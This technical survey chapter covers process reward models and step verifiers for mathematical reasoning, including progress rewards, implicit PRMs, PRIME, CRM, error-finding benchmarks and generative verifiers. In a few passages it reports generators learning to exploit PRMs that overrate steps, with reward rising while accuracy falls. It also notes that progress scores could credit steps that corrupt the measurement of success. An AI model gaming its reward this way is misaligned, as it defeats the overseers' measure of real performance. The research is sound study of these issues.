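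### Measuring progress with a different model

Adding the generator's own progress to the reward wouldn't help in reinforcement learning. The standard update already compares each step with the average result from the same point, which amounts to weighting the step by $A$, so adding more of the same quantity makes the update larger without changing its direction. And if the generator almost always fails, its chance of success is near zero before and after nearly every step, so there is almost no progress to measure.

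Setlur and colleagues therefore measured progress with another model, which they called the prover. If $\pi$ is the generator and $\mu$ the prover, the combined reward for a step is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much progress counts. The first term keeps training tied to the generator's own final answers. The second asks whether the step made the problem easier for the prover.

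A very strong or very weak prover can't distinguish steps that make progress from steps that don't. Suppose one step repeats that Maya bought 3 boxes of 12 pens, and another calculates that she has 36 pens. A very strong prover could solve the problem before and after either step, and a very weak one would fail at both points, so both steps score zero with either prover.

One way to get a prover of middling strength is to let the generator try $K$ times and keep the best attempt. If one attempt succeeds with probability $Q$ and the system always recognises a right answer, the prover succeeds with probability $1 - (1-Q)^K$. For a step that raises the generator's chance from 0.10 to 0.20, this gives:

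| Prover | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, one attempt | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 attempts | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Best of 32 attempts | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Setlur and colleagues proved a more general version for an idealised form of training. The guaranteed improvement is larger when the prover's progress scores vary more among the steps the generator might take, and smaller when the prover and the generator rank those steps in opposite ways. The result doesn't require the prover to be the better model, so a weak model can help train a stronger one.

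### Results on Gemma 2

*Rewarding Progress* introduced the process advantage verifier (PAV), which is trained to predict the prover's progress, and tested it on MATH with three sizes of Gemma 2 as generators. The training labels came from rollouts, as in *Math-Shepherd*, but the prover generated the rollouts. Covering many solutions with few rollouts each worked better when the sampling budget was small, while more rollouts per step helped more when it was larger.

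Beam search with PAVs was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. The paper's abstract reports that it was also 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient, though the results section reports 10 times for the two smaller models. This comparison changes both the score and the search method. With the 9-billion-parameter generator and 128 samples, using the PAV only to rank finished solutions was about 4% more accurate than using the ORM, so a good part of the improvement came from the search.

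The choice of prover affected results roughly as the theory predicts. For the 2-billion-parameter generator, a prover that took the best of 4 attempts worked better than one that took the best of 2 or 32. When Setlur and colleagues used the three Gemma models as provers for one another, the largest generator did best with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover rather than itself.

The reinforcement learning results are more direct evidence against the doubt raised by gains of only 1 to 2 points. Training with the combined reward improved the 2-billion-parameter model by 11% and the 9-billion-parameter model by 15%. Both models ended more than 7% above those trained on outcome rewards alone, and they reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. The smallest model was the best prover for both generators, even though each generator surpassed it within a few updates.

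Setlur and colleagues attribute the gain to exploration. An outcome reward lowers the probability of every step in a failed solution, including the good ones. A progress reward can raise the probability of a good step even if the solution later fails, so the generator keeps producing useful beginnings. As evidence, they report that after outcome-only training, the smaller model was less likely to produce at least one right answer in 64 or more attempts than before reinforcement learning. Progress rewards avoided that loss. With beam search, the model trained on progress rewards also solved hard problems with 16 or 32 samples that the original model had failed to solve with 256.

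### Step scores without step labels

PAVs still need rollouts from many points in every training solution. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, the method that compares a solution's probability under two language models, needs only final-answer labels. Its score for step $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the fixed reference model. A step scores above zero if training on right and wrong solutions has made it more probable. The step scores add up to the solution's score, $r(y)$. The paper calls the result an implicit PRM.

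The running total of these scores resembles a Monte Carlo label. For any beginning of a solution,

$$\sum_{i \le t} r_i = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\right],$$

where the average is over the ways the reference model might finish. When $\beta$ is very large, the right-hand side is the average score of those finished solutions, which corresponds to a soft label. When $\beta$ is very small, it is the best score among them, which corresponds to a hard label. Each step's score is the change in this total, so it is a form of progress too. But the equation is an algebraic fact about any two language models. It guarantees that the step scores agree with the solution score, and leaves open whether either one is accurate.

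The researchers trained on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each and tested best-of-N on MATH-500 with three generators. The best version averaged 50.4%, compared with 47.8% for a PRM trained on the same data with *Math-Shepherd* labels. A second version averaged 48.4% and took about a thirty-ninth of the computation to develop. A third averaged 45.7%, while ranking solutions by their probability under the reference model, with no verifier training, gave 45.8%. Scoring also takes more computation because it requires running two language models.

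The researchers caution that step labels may still be useful, even though their own attempt to add them failed. Their labels came from noisy rollouts, and there may be a better way to train on them.

### Updating the verifier during training

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used implicit PRMs to stop the generator from drifting towards outputs that a fixed reward model overrates. Retraining the reward model during the run would help, but an ordinary PRM would need new step labels each time, while an implicit PRM needs only the answer checks that the run already produces. Their method, PRIME, is unrelated to the 2026 benchmark of the same name.

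The generator and the PRM start as copies of the same model. In each round, the generator writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a rule-based checker grades them. The system discards problems that are too easy or too hard, scores every token of the remaining solutions, and updates the PRM on the checker's verdicts. Then it updates the generator, weighting token $t$ by

$$A_t = \sum_{s \ge t} \gamma^{\,s-t}\,(r_s - b_r) + (r_o - b_o).$$

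Here $r_s$ is the PRM's score for token $s$, $r_o$ is the checker's verdict on the solution, and $b_r$ and $b_o$ are averages over the other solutions to the same problem. The discount $\gamma$ can make later tokens count for less. At the start, the PRM and the reference model are identical, so every $r_s$ is zero and only the checker has an effect.

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and programming. These are percentages of problems solved, and the last column averages seven test sets:

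| Training | Rounds | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 66.2 | 3.3 | 28.8 |
| Checker only | 240 | 73.2 | 20.0 | 36.9 |
| PRIME | 240 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 41.0 |
| PRIME | 592 | 79.2 | 26.7 | 43.9 |

PRIME led by about four points after the same number of rounds and was still 3.7% ahead in a longer comparison of 800 rounds. It needed 40% as many rounds to reach the checker-only run's training reward. Each round took 680 seconds instead of 531, so it got there in about half the time. The averages are noisy, however. PRIME's was 36.8 after 80 rounds and 36.5 after 160, so much of its lead appeared late.

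Cui and colleagues compared fixed PRMs with updated ones. They trained a PRM in advance on 500,000 extra examples. When they left it fixed, its accuracy at telling right solutions from wrong ones was high at first but fell steadily as the generator changed. PRMs they kept updating became more accurate. The best results came from a PRM that started from the generator's own parameters, without the advance training.

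At the time, the leading reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, relied on outcome rewards. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) later extended the implicit approach to agents, which act over many turns. Its method learns by comparing two attempts at the same task.

### Tying the step scores to the final answer

Step scores can mislead training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that summing imperfect step rewards also sums their errors, and that a generator can learn to produce steps that the PRM overrates. PURE, one of the methods it covers, uses the lowest step reward instead of the sum, so a solution gains nothing from extra high-scoring steps.

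Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, changed what the PRM predicts. In their method, conditional reward modelling (CRM), $h(t)$ is the probability that step $t$ is where the solution goes wrong, given that it was still on course before. The reward for a step and the chance $S$ that a solution of $T$ steps reaches the right answer are

$$r_t = \log(1 - h(t)), \qquad S = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1 - h(t)) = e^{\,r_1 + \dots + r_T}.$$

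$S$ is the same product that Lightman and colleagues used to combine step scores in 2023, but here it is part of the training loss. The loss raises $S$ for correct solutions and lowers it for incorrect ones. For incorrect solutions, it also trains the PRM to locate the first mistake, using *Math-Shepherd* labels.

Those step labels made a large difference to CRM's accuracy. When CRM chose among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, it solved 38.2% with no labels for the first mistake, 47.6% with a tenth of them, and 56.6% with all of them. Majority voting solved 44.8%. In beam search with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a budget of 100, CRM reached 64.1% on MATH-500, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary PRM and 52.6% for the implicit PRM. Both sets of results seem to conflict with the finding that step labels added nothing to an implicit PRM. However, Zhang and colleagues built all the rival verifiers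 themselves and trained them on *Math-Shepherd* data, which may not suit an implicit PRM.

They also used the scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. Averaging their six results gives:

| Reward | Without answer checks | With answer checks |
|---|---|---|
| No step scores | – | 43.7 |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | – |
| PURE | 42.2 | 46.7 |
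| PRIME | – | 44.5 |
| CRM | 48.5 | 49.7 |

The generator did better with CRM scores alone than with answer checks alone. This result calls for some caution because two of the six sets are AIME exams with 30 questions each, and CRM's largest lead was on one of them. The method also depends on an answer key, which was used to produce the PRM's training labels.

With the ordinary PRM, the generator's reward rose while its accuracy fell, and its solutions became repetitive. CRM training did not collapse this way. One likely reason is that $\log(1 - h(t))$ is never positive, so an extra step can lower the total reward but can't raise it.

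Later papers combined the two signals in other ways. *PRPO* (2026) rescales the PRM's scores within a solution, then moves them all up or down according to the final answer. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained a PRM without answer keys. A generator trained with that PRM's rewards averaged 44.1% on a group of mathematics tests, about the same as PRIME's 43.6%.

### What a step score is for

In 2022 and 2023, annotators marked whether each step was valid. PAVs, implicit PRMs and CRM instead score a step by its effect on the final answer. Monte Carlo labels had already measured this effect, but as a substitute for human judgements of validity. Setlur and colleagues made measuring it the goal of step scoring, and said that this departed from the conventional view.

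They argue that a generator may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach a solution, and that penalising those steps could make it worse at finding right answers. Cui and colleagues add that a wrong step can be useful if it rules out an approach, and that it is often unclear what counts as correct partway through a solution. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise proposes judging PRMs by their effect on what the generator learns. The case for this is strong if people will use only the final answer. The gains in reinforcement learning are also larger than those from earlier automatic PRMs.

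A step's validity matters more when someone will rely on the reasoning, as a student does, or when a task has no short answer to check, as with a proof. Validity also doesn't depend on which prover completes the solution, whereas the same step's progress score can be 0.25 with one prover and 0.03 with another. Some recent work aims to judge validity without human labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) learns from final answers, but defines an error as a step whose conclusion is false or does not follow from earlier steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* also aims to locate the first incorrect step.

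The safety argument for supervising the process doesn't carry over to progress scores either. Added up over a solution, the changes in the chance of success come to

$$\sum_{t} A_t = (1 \text{ or } 0) - V(\text{start}),$$

which is the final-answer reward minus a constant. Progress scores spread the outcome over the steps, so a step that corrupted the measurement of success would count as progress. Uesato and colleagues had wanted an evaluator to rate each action on its own merits in order to avoid exactly that.

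The problem about Maya's pens shows how much the two aims can differ. If a prover has a 0.9 chance of reaching 7 after candidate 4 correctly finds that 28 pens are left, the candidate's last step, 28 ÷ 4 = 7, earns 0.1. If the prover has only a 0.2 chance after candidate 5 writes 12 − 8 = 4, that candidate's last step, 4 + 3 = 7, earns 0.8 even though it wrongly adds boxes to pens.

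## 2024–2026: Tests of whether verifiers find the error

Most of the evidence for step verifiers up to 2024 came from best-of-N, which gives a verifier credit for choosing any solution with the right final answer, even if the reasoning is wrong. A verifier that finds errors can therefore score lower than one that doesn't. Suppose the only solutions to Maya's problem are candidate 5, which reaches the right answer, 7, by luck, and candidate 3, which gets its last division wrong. A verifier that finds the error in both could choose either, while one that only recognises 7 as a likely answer will choose candidate 5 and be marked right.

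Two 72-billion-parameter verifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team, an ORM and a PRM, show how little best-of-N can reveal about a verifier's ability to find errors. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that when they chose among eight solutions, the ORM averaged 68.9% and the PRM 69.3% over seven sets of mathematics problems. On a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, the ORM scored 38.9 out of 100 and the PRM 78.3.

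*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* found that drawing more samples did not significantly reduce the share of right answers that rested on flawed reasoning, whether the solutions were chosen by best-of-N, weighted voting or tree search. The finding is based on people's reading of the chosen solutions.

### Finding the first mistake

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test on which the two Qwen verifiers differed so much. For each of its 3,400 solutions, a verifier must identify the first step with an error or report that there is no error. For Maya's problem, the correct responses would be step 2 for candidate 1, step 1 for candidate 5, and no error for candidate 4.

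The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and a language model then moved the line breaks so that each step held one complete piece of reasoning. The researchers chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the errors, with reference solutions to consult because they hesitated over olympiad problems without them. Three experts marked each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more marked it until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because too few experts agreed, so the benchmark probably leaves out some of the hardest cases.

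Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found errors in the reasoning of 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Monte Carlo labels can miss such errors because they depend only on final answers.

The score combines two accuracies. If $a_e$ is the share of flawed solutions for which the verifier names exactly the right step, and $a_c$ is the share of sound solutions that it accepts, the score is their harmonic mean,

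$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}.$$

$F_1$ is a harmonic mean, so it stays low if either number is low. One PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels accepted 95.0% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but located the error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones. Its $F_1$ was 7.7, compared with an ordinary average of 49.5.

Zheng and colleagues compared PRMs with general language models that they had prompted to act as critics, reading a solution step by step and reporting the first error:

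| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM, *Math-Shepherd* (7B) | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| PRM, Skywork (7B) | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| PRM, trained on PRM800K (7B) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Critic, Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| Critic, GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Critic, QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
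| Critic, o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The best critics did better than every PRM, and the two that write out long reasoning before answering, QwQ and o1-mini, did best. But the comparison is uneven, because the open critics in the table have four to ten times as many parameters as the PRMs and each used a vote over eight attempts. At equal size, the PRM did better. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.9 as a prompted critic and 56.5 after training on PRM800K. Step labels therefore taught a small model to find errors, but the labels had to be good. On olympiad problems, the PRM trained on human labels kept most of its GSM8K score, although all its training problems came from MATH, while the Skywork PRM lost more than two thirds of its score.

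Finding the first error is also harder than judging steps one at a time, since the verifier has to be right about every step up to that point. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) measured both on 100 synthetic traces of 7 to 10 steps. Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of steps correctly and found the first error in 82.5% of traces. For GPT-4o, the figures were 47.9% and 16.0%.

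### Nine kinds of error

ProcessBench treats all mistakes alike. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, sorted them into types by starting from correct PRM800K solutions and having GPT-4o insert a particular flaw into each. The result is 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels in nine categories:

- **Simplicity:** redundant steps, and circular reasoning that returns to an earlier step.
- **Soundness:** false statements, contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from a setting where they don't apply, and false statements made with great confidence.
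- **Sensitivity:** missing conditions, and subtly altered statements that look correct. The last category contains different correct solutions to one problem, all of which the verifier should accept.

The score is a weighted combination of how well a verifier identifies correct steps and how well it identifies flawed ones. People scored 83.8 and random guessing scored 50.0. The best models, o1-mini and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, scored 68.8, although o1-mini was tested on only a sample of 394 cases. The best PRM scored 68.2, while the *Math-Shepherd* PRM scored 47.0, which is worse than guessing.

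Some PRMs accepted most steps, including flawed ones. ReasonEval-7B judged 95.5% of correct steps correctly but only 21.2% of flawed ones. This tendency also raises average scores. The 14 PRMs averaged 69.7 on sensitivity mainly because they scored 95.3 on the multiple-solution cases, which contain no errors. They averaged 54.4 on missing conditions.

They did worst on simplicity, with an average of 51.7. This may not be a failing, because a redundant step can still be valid, and a PRM trained to judge correctness should accept valid steps.

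Song and colleagues then used seven of the PRMs for best-of-8 selection and compared the ranking by selection result with the ranking by PRMBench score. Somers' D, which is 1 when rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was −0.05. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven but the second-best selection result. The selection results were within 2.4 points of one another, so their order may be mostly noise. If so, best-of-8 selection could hardly distinguish these verifiers.

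### Comparing three sources of labels

The Qwen researchers had encountered the same disagreement while building a PRM. They began with Monte Carlo labels, using eight rollouts per step on six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems. In best-of-8 selection, the PRMs averaged 65.5% with hard labels and 64.4% with soft labels, below the 66.2% from majority voting. On ProcessBench both scored 40.2, well below the 56.5 of the PRM trained on PRM800K, which had fewer examples.

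To find out why, the *Lessons* study compared Monte Carlo labels with human labels and with labels from a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, that read each solution and judged its steps. All the PRMs started from the same 7-billion-parameter model:

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 (%) | ProcessBench ($F_1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
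| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

In the last three rows, the two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, which use the same solutions and differ only in the labels. The human labels are for different solutions, so their lead may be partly due to the data.

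Monte Carlo labels did best on GSM8K, where the PRM trained on the Qwen version of them scored 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the model judge's labels. On Omni-MATH, the same PRM located 12.1% of errors and accepted only 54.4% of sound solutions, while the PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted 95.4%. This is consistent with the tendency of completers to fail on hard problems even when they start from valid steps.

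The researchers responded with consensus filtering, keeping a solution for training only if the rollouts and the model judge placed the first error at the same point, or both found none. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A PRM trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 results barely changed. The two labelling methods tend to fail for different reasons, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either alone, though they can still agree on a wrong label. In this experiment, the benefit over using the judge alone was a smaller training set, but producing it still required rollouts and judgements for all 860,000 solutions.

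Filtering also settled whether hard or soft labels work better, which *Math-Shepherd* had left open. On 3 million unfiltered examples, the two gave similar results. After filtering reduced the set to 1.5 million, hard labels were clearly better on both tests. The researchers reason that a step is either valid or not, so a soft label of 0.6 on a valid step teaches the PRM something false. Results also got worse as they raised the threshold for hard labels.

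The released PRMs combine hard labels with consensus filtering. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 67.6% in best-of-8 selection and 73.5 on ProcessBench, ahead of majority voting and of GPT-4o as a critic but behind o1-mini. On solutions from a 72-billion-parameter generator, it scored 69.9%, slightly below majority voting at 70.2%.

### Drifting towards the answer

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. Best-of-N tests can't penalise these because they check only the final answer. On the 259 from Omni-MATH, the *Math-Shepherd* PRM found the error in 14.7% of solutions, the PRM trained on PRM800K in 28.2%, and the two released Qwen PRMs in 56.0% and 64.5%.

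The Qwen researchers also looked at where each PRM gave its lowest score, which largely determines whether a system chooses the solution. For four public PRMs, including *Math-Shepherd*'s and two versions of the implicit PRM from Cui and colleagues, the lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually states the answer, so these PRMs acted much like ORMs. The proportion was far lower for the released Qwen PRMs.

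The *Lessons* study attributes this pattern to the practice of developing PRMs to do well at best-of-N. That is plausible, but the study compares finished models and doesn't follow one as its developers tune it. The training labels could produce the same pattern without that tuning, because a Monte Carlo label on the last step is the same as the final-answer label, and implicit PRMs learn only from final-answer labels.

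The 2023 and 2024 gains from *Math-Shepherd* and OmegaPRM in choosing final answers still stand, but they were never good evidence that the PRMs could tell valid steps from invalid ones. On ProcessBench, the *Math-Shepherd* PRM mostly couldn't. Training on the human labels in PRM800K instead of *Math-Shepherd*'s labels improved best-of-8 selection by only 0.6 points but nearly doubled the ProcessBench score. These results don't affect the trace errors that Uesato and colleagues measured in 2022, because people had read those solutions.

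Better error-finding doesn't necessarily produce more right answers. The Qwen researchers used their 72-billion-parameter PRM to choose the best of eight candidates at every step of a search. This averaged 66.6%, while the ORM of the same size reached 66.5% by choosing among eight finished solutions. The researchers suggest that an estimate of future success may suit search better than a judgement of the current step. Setlur and colleagues had argued something similar.

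Developers now commonly report a step-level test alongside best-of-N. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still found Qwen's PRM the strongest overall in its ProcessBench comparison, and concluded that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors.

### Stronger generators and altered solutions

Doing well on ProcessBench doesn't guarantee that a verifier can check stronger models' solutions. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for proofs or other open-ended answers. Human experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps, and counted a step as wrong if it lacked sufficient support or depended on an earlier mistake. On finding the first error, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench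 but 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama-3.3-70B, used as a critic, fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The weaker verifiers marked nearly every step correct. GPT-5 scored highest on Hard2Verify, at 69.7.

*EST-PRM* (2026) altered solutions without changing the correct step labels, but the scores of five public PRMs shifted. The *Math-Shepherd* and Skywork PRMs were most sensitive to changes in position, and Qwen's to extra steps. The most accurate PRM on ordinary solutions was not always the most stable.

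### Checking the reasoning during training

The 2026 benchmark *PRIME*, which is separate from Cui and colleagues' training method of the same name, tests whether a verifier detects when a correct answer rests on unsound reasoning. Its 2,530 cases are solutions to university-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. To find difficult cases, the researchers had the open model GPT-OSS-120B judge each solution eight times and kept those that received mixed verdicts. Eighteen experts then recorded whether the answer was correct and whether the derivation supported it. Unlike ProcessBench, *PRIME* doesn't require the verifier to locate the error.

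CompassVerifier-32B, a model trained to compare answers with a key, judged 88.7% of final answers correctly but only 73.3% of solutions as a whole. Its accuracy on lucky guesses was 4.7%. GPT-OSS-120B reached 45.9% on these, even though the selection of test cases favoured ones that it found confusing. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall accuracy, at 88.6%.

The researchers also tested whether this ability matters in reinforcement learning. They trained two generators with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, once with a reward for a right answer and once with the reward

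$$R = \mathbb{1}(\text{answer right}) \times \mathbb{1}(\text{reasoning sound}).$$

Across seven test sets, the stricter reward raised the average score from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter generator and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger generator's score fell on one set, SuperGPQA, from 41.3% to 31.6%. Both runs used the same model as the verifier, so the gain is good evidence that checking the reasoning helped. The researchers scored only final answers, so it is unknown whether the generators also reasoned more soundly.

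The paper proposes using the benchmark to choose verifiers for training. Across five verifiers, the benchmark score accounted for more than 92% of the variation in how well the trained generators did ($R^2 > 0.92$). Five is a small sample, and the higher-scoring verifiers were mostly stronger models in general.

### Choosing answers without reading the reasoning

A verifier can also match PRMs at picking answers without looking at a single step. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies solve each problem once, and then chose the candidate solution whose answer was most common among the four. The candidates were 12 solutions by Qwen3-235B, one of the four models. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the last row shows what a perfect choice would achieve:

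| Method of choice | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the 12 candidates | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| AceMath-72B (an ORM) | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| Agreement among four models | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Perfect choice | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

Agreement was best or tied for best on all four sets, but some of its leads are within noise, including those over AceMath on MATH-500 and the Qwen PRM on GPQA. It also requires generating four full solutions per problem, whereas a PRM only has to score the candidates.

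The method works because different models tend to make different mistakes. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples from one model and 0.47 between models from different families. What agreement can't catch is a mistake that every model makes. If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$, and a model that fails gives the most tempting wrong answer with probability $s$, then all $M$ models agree on that answer with probability

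$$s^M\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^M\right],$$

where the average is over problems. Take four models that each solve half the problems, with $s = 0.5$. If every problem is a coin flip for every model, they agree on a wrong answer 0.4% of the time. If they all fail on the same half, the figure is 3.1%.

Liu measured 0.4% on MATH-500 and 3.0% on GPQA, where the shared errors included giving a thermochemical quantity in the usual textbook unit.

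## 2024–2026: Verifiers that write out their reasoning

The critics that did best on ProcessBench wrote long analyses before giving their verdicts, while the PRMs they beat returned only a score for each step. A scalar, or discriminative, verifier outputs only numbers, so it has to do all its checking while it reads the solution. A generative verifier writes an analysis and bases its verdict on that, which lets it redo a calculation or reread the question before deciding.

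In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) show both kinds of verifier checking the same flawed solution. In the problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix for $10 a month. He also takes Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at a 20% discount for the bundle. How much does he save? The solution calculates the bundle's price as 80% of $10, or $8, and gives his savings as $42. But $10 is the price of each service, so the bundle costs $16 and Tim saves $34.

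The scalar verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the bundle's price as $16, marked the step incorrect and output "No". Its average score over 32 such analyses was 0.0015.

### Training on "Yes" and "No"

Zhang and colleagues called their method GenRM. In its simplest form, a language model reads a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Training teaches the model to answer "Yes" for correct solutions and "No" for incorrect ones, and the probability it assigns to "Yes" is the solution's score. This version did about as well as a scalar verifier, or slightly better.

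The larger gain came from having the model write an analysis $v$ before it answers. Analyses vary from sample to sample and some contain mistakes, so the score for solution $y$ to problem $x$ is an average over $K$ of them:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i).$$

Zhang and colleagues used $K = 32$. They had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write the training analyses for GSM8K and kept only those with the right verdict. A guess is right half the time, so this filter alone would have kept many flawed analyses. They therefore also gave Gemini another solution that had reached the correct answer, which made errors easier to spot. The verifier never received these reference solutions. Training on several analyses of each solution also helped, perhaps because their errors differed.

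The team trained small Gemma models as verifiers and had them choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions. On GSM8K this raised accuracy from 73% for a single answer to 93.4%. On MATH-500, which is much harder than anything in the verifier's training data, accuracy rose from 28% to 44.6%. These are the results on mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, for verifiers trained only on grade-school problems and choosing among 32 solutions:

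| MMLU subject | Single answer | Scalar verifier | GenRM with analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

Most of the improvement over a single answer comes from using a verifier at all. Having the verifier write out its analysis adds another 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger gains on harder subjects.

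The analyses don't always give a clear verdict. In one MATH example, the solution simplifies an equation incorrectly. The scalar verifier scored the solution 0.827 and GenRM scored it 0.438, so many of GenRM's 32 analyses must have missed the error.

### Reasoning models as step checkers

In 2024, language models needed training to write useful verdicts on solutions. Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted to judge solutions without such training, did worse than smaller Gemma verifiers trained on its analyses. This changed with open models that reason at length before answering, such as QwQ and the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. These models already check and revise their work while solving a problem, so developers could turn them into judges with little further training.

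Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, prompted several reasoning models to check solutions step by step. Changing a few words of the instruction could change the ProcessBench score by 3 or 4 points. The models sometimes solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they reached the token limit. Accurate analyses were mostly under 3,000 tokens, while many of the inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000.

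To fix this, the researchers had QwQ-32B-Preview analyse solutions from PRM800K. They kept an analysis only if it was in the right format, was not too long, and agreed with the human label on every step. They stopped at 1,000 analyses, which cover about 8,000 step labels. Fine-tuning the largest model on these took 4.5 hours on a single GPU. On ProcessBench, the resulting model, ThinkPRM, scored up to 8 points higher than a scalar PRM built from the same base model and trained on all 712,000 labels.

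The figure of 8,000 probably understates slightly how many labels the method used, since the researchers may have used others to reject analyses. They also found that the labels improved the PRM. When they filtered only by whether the last verdict matched the final answer, they got 128,000 analyses instead of 65,000, but the resulting PRM was substantially worse.

ThinkPRM also outperformed the scalar PRM outside mathematics, by 8% on 86 physics questions from GPQA and by 4.5% on 200 programming problems, but these leads come to only about seven and nine items. Khalifa and colleagues report that ThinkPRM's scores bunch near 0 and 1, which makes them less useful for ranking, and that once it has called one step wrong, it is more likely to reject later steps.

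Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used no new human labels in *GenPRM* and added code execution as a second kind of check. For each step, GenPRM writes an analysis and then a short program that tests the step. The system runs the program, and GenPRM reads the output before answering "Yes" or "No". For the step "28 ÷ 4 = 9" from Maya's problem, the program would print 7.

The labels came from rollouts, with a change to deal with mistakes that the completer repairs. A step counted as good only if

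$$\frac{\text{success rate after the step}}{\text{success rate before it}} \geq 0.8.$$

A step that cuts the success rate from 0.5 to 0.1 has a ratio of 0.2 and is labeled incorrect, whereas ordinary hard labeling would have marked it correct. QwQ-32B wrote the analyses and programs and also judged each solution itself. The researchers then filtered by consensus, as the Qwen team had done, removing about 51% of the data and leaving 23,000 examples.

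The 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scored 75.2 on ProcessBench with one analysis per step and 80.5 with eight. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter scalar PRM scored 78.3. A version of GenPRM trained on the same data to answer only "Yes" or "No" scored 60.0, so most of the gain came from writing out the analysis. The programs contributed less than the analyses. With eight samples, a model trained only on analyses scored 78.8, and one trained only on programs scored 69.6.

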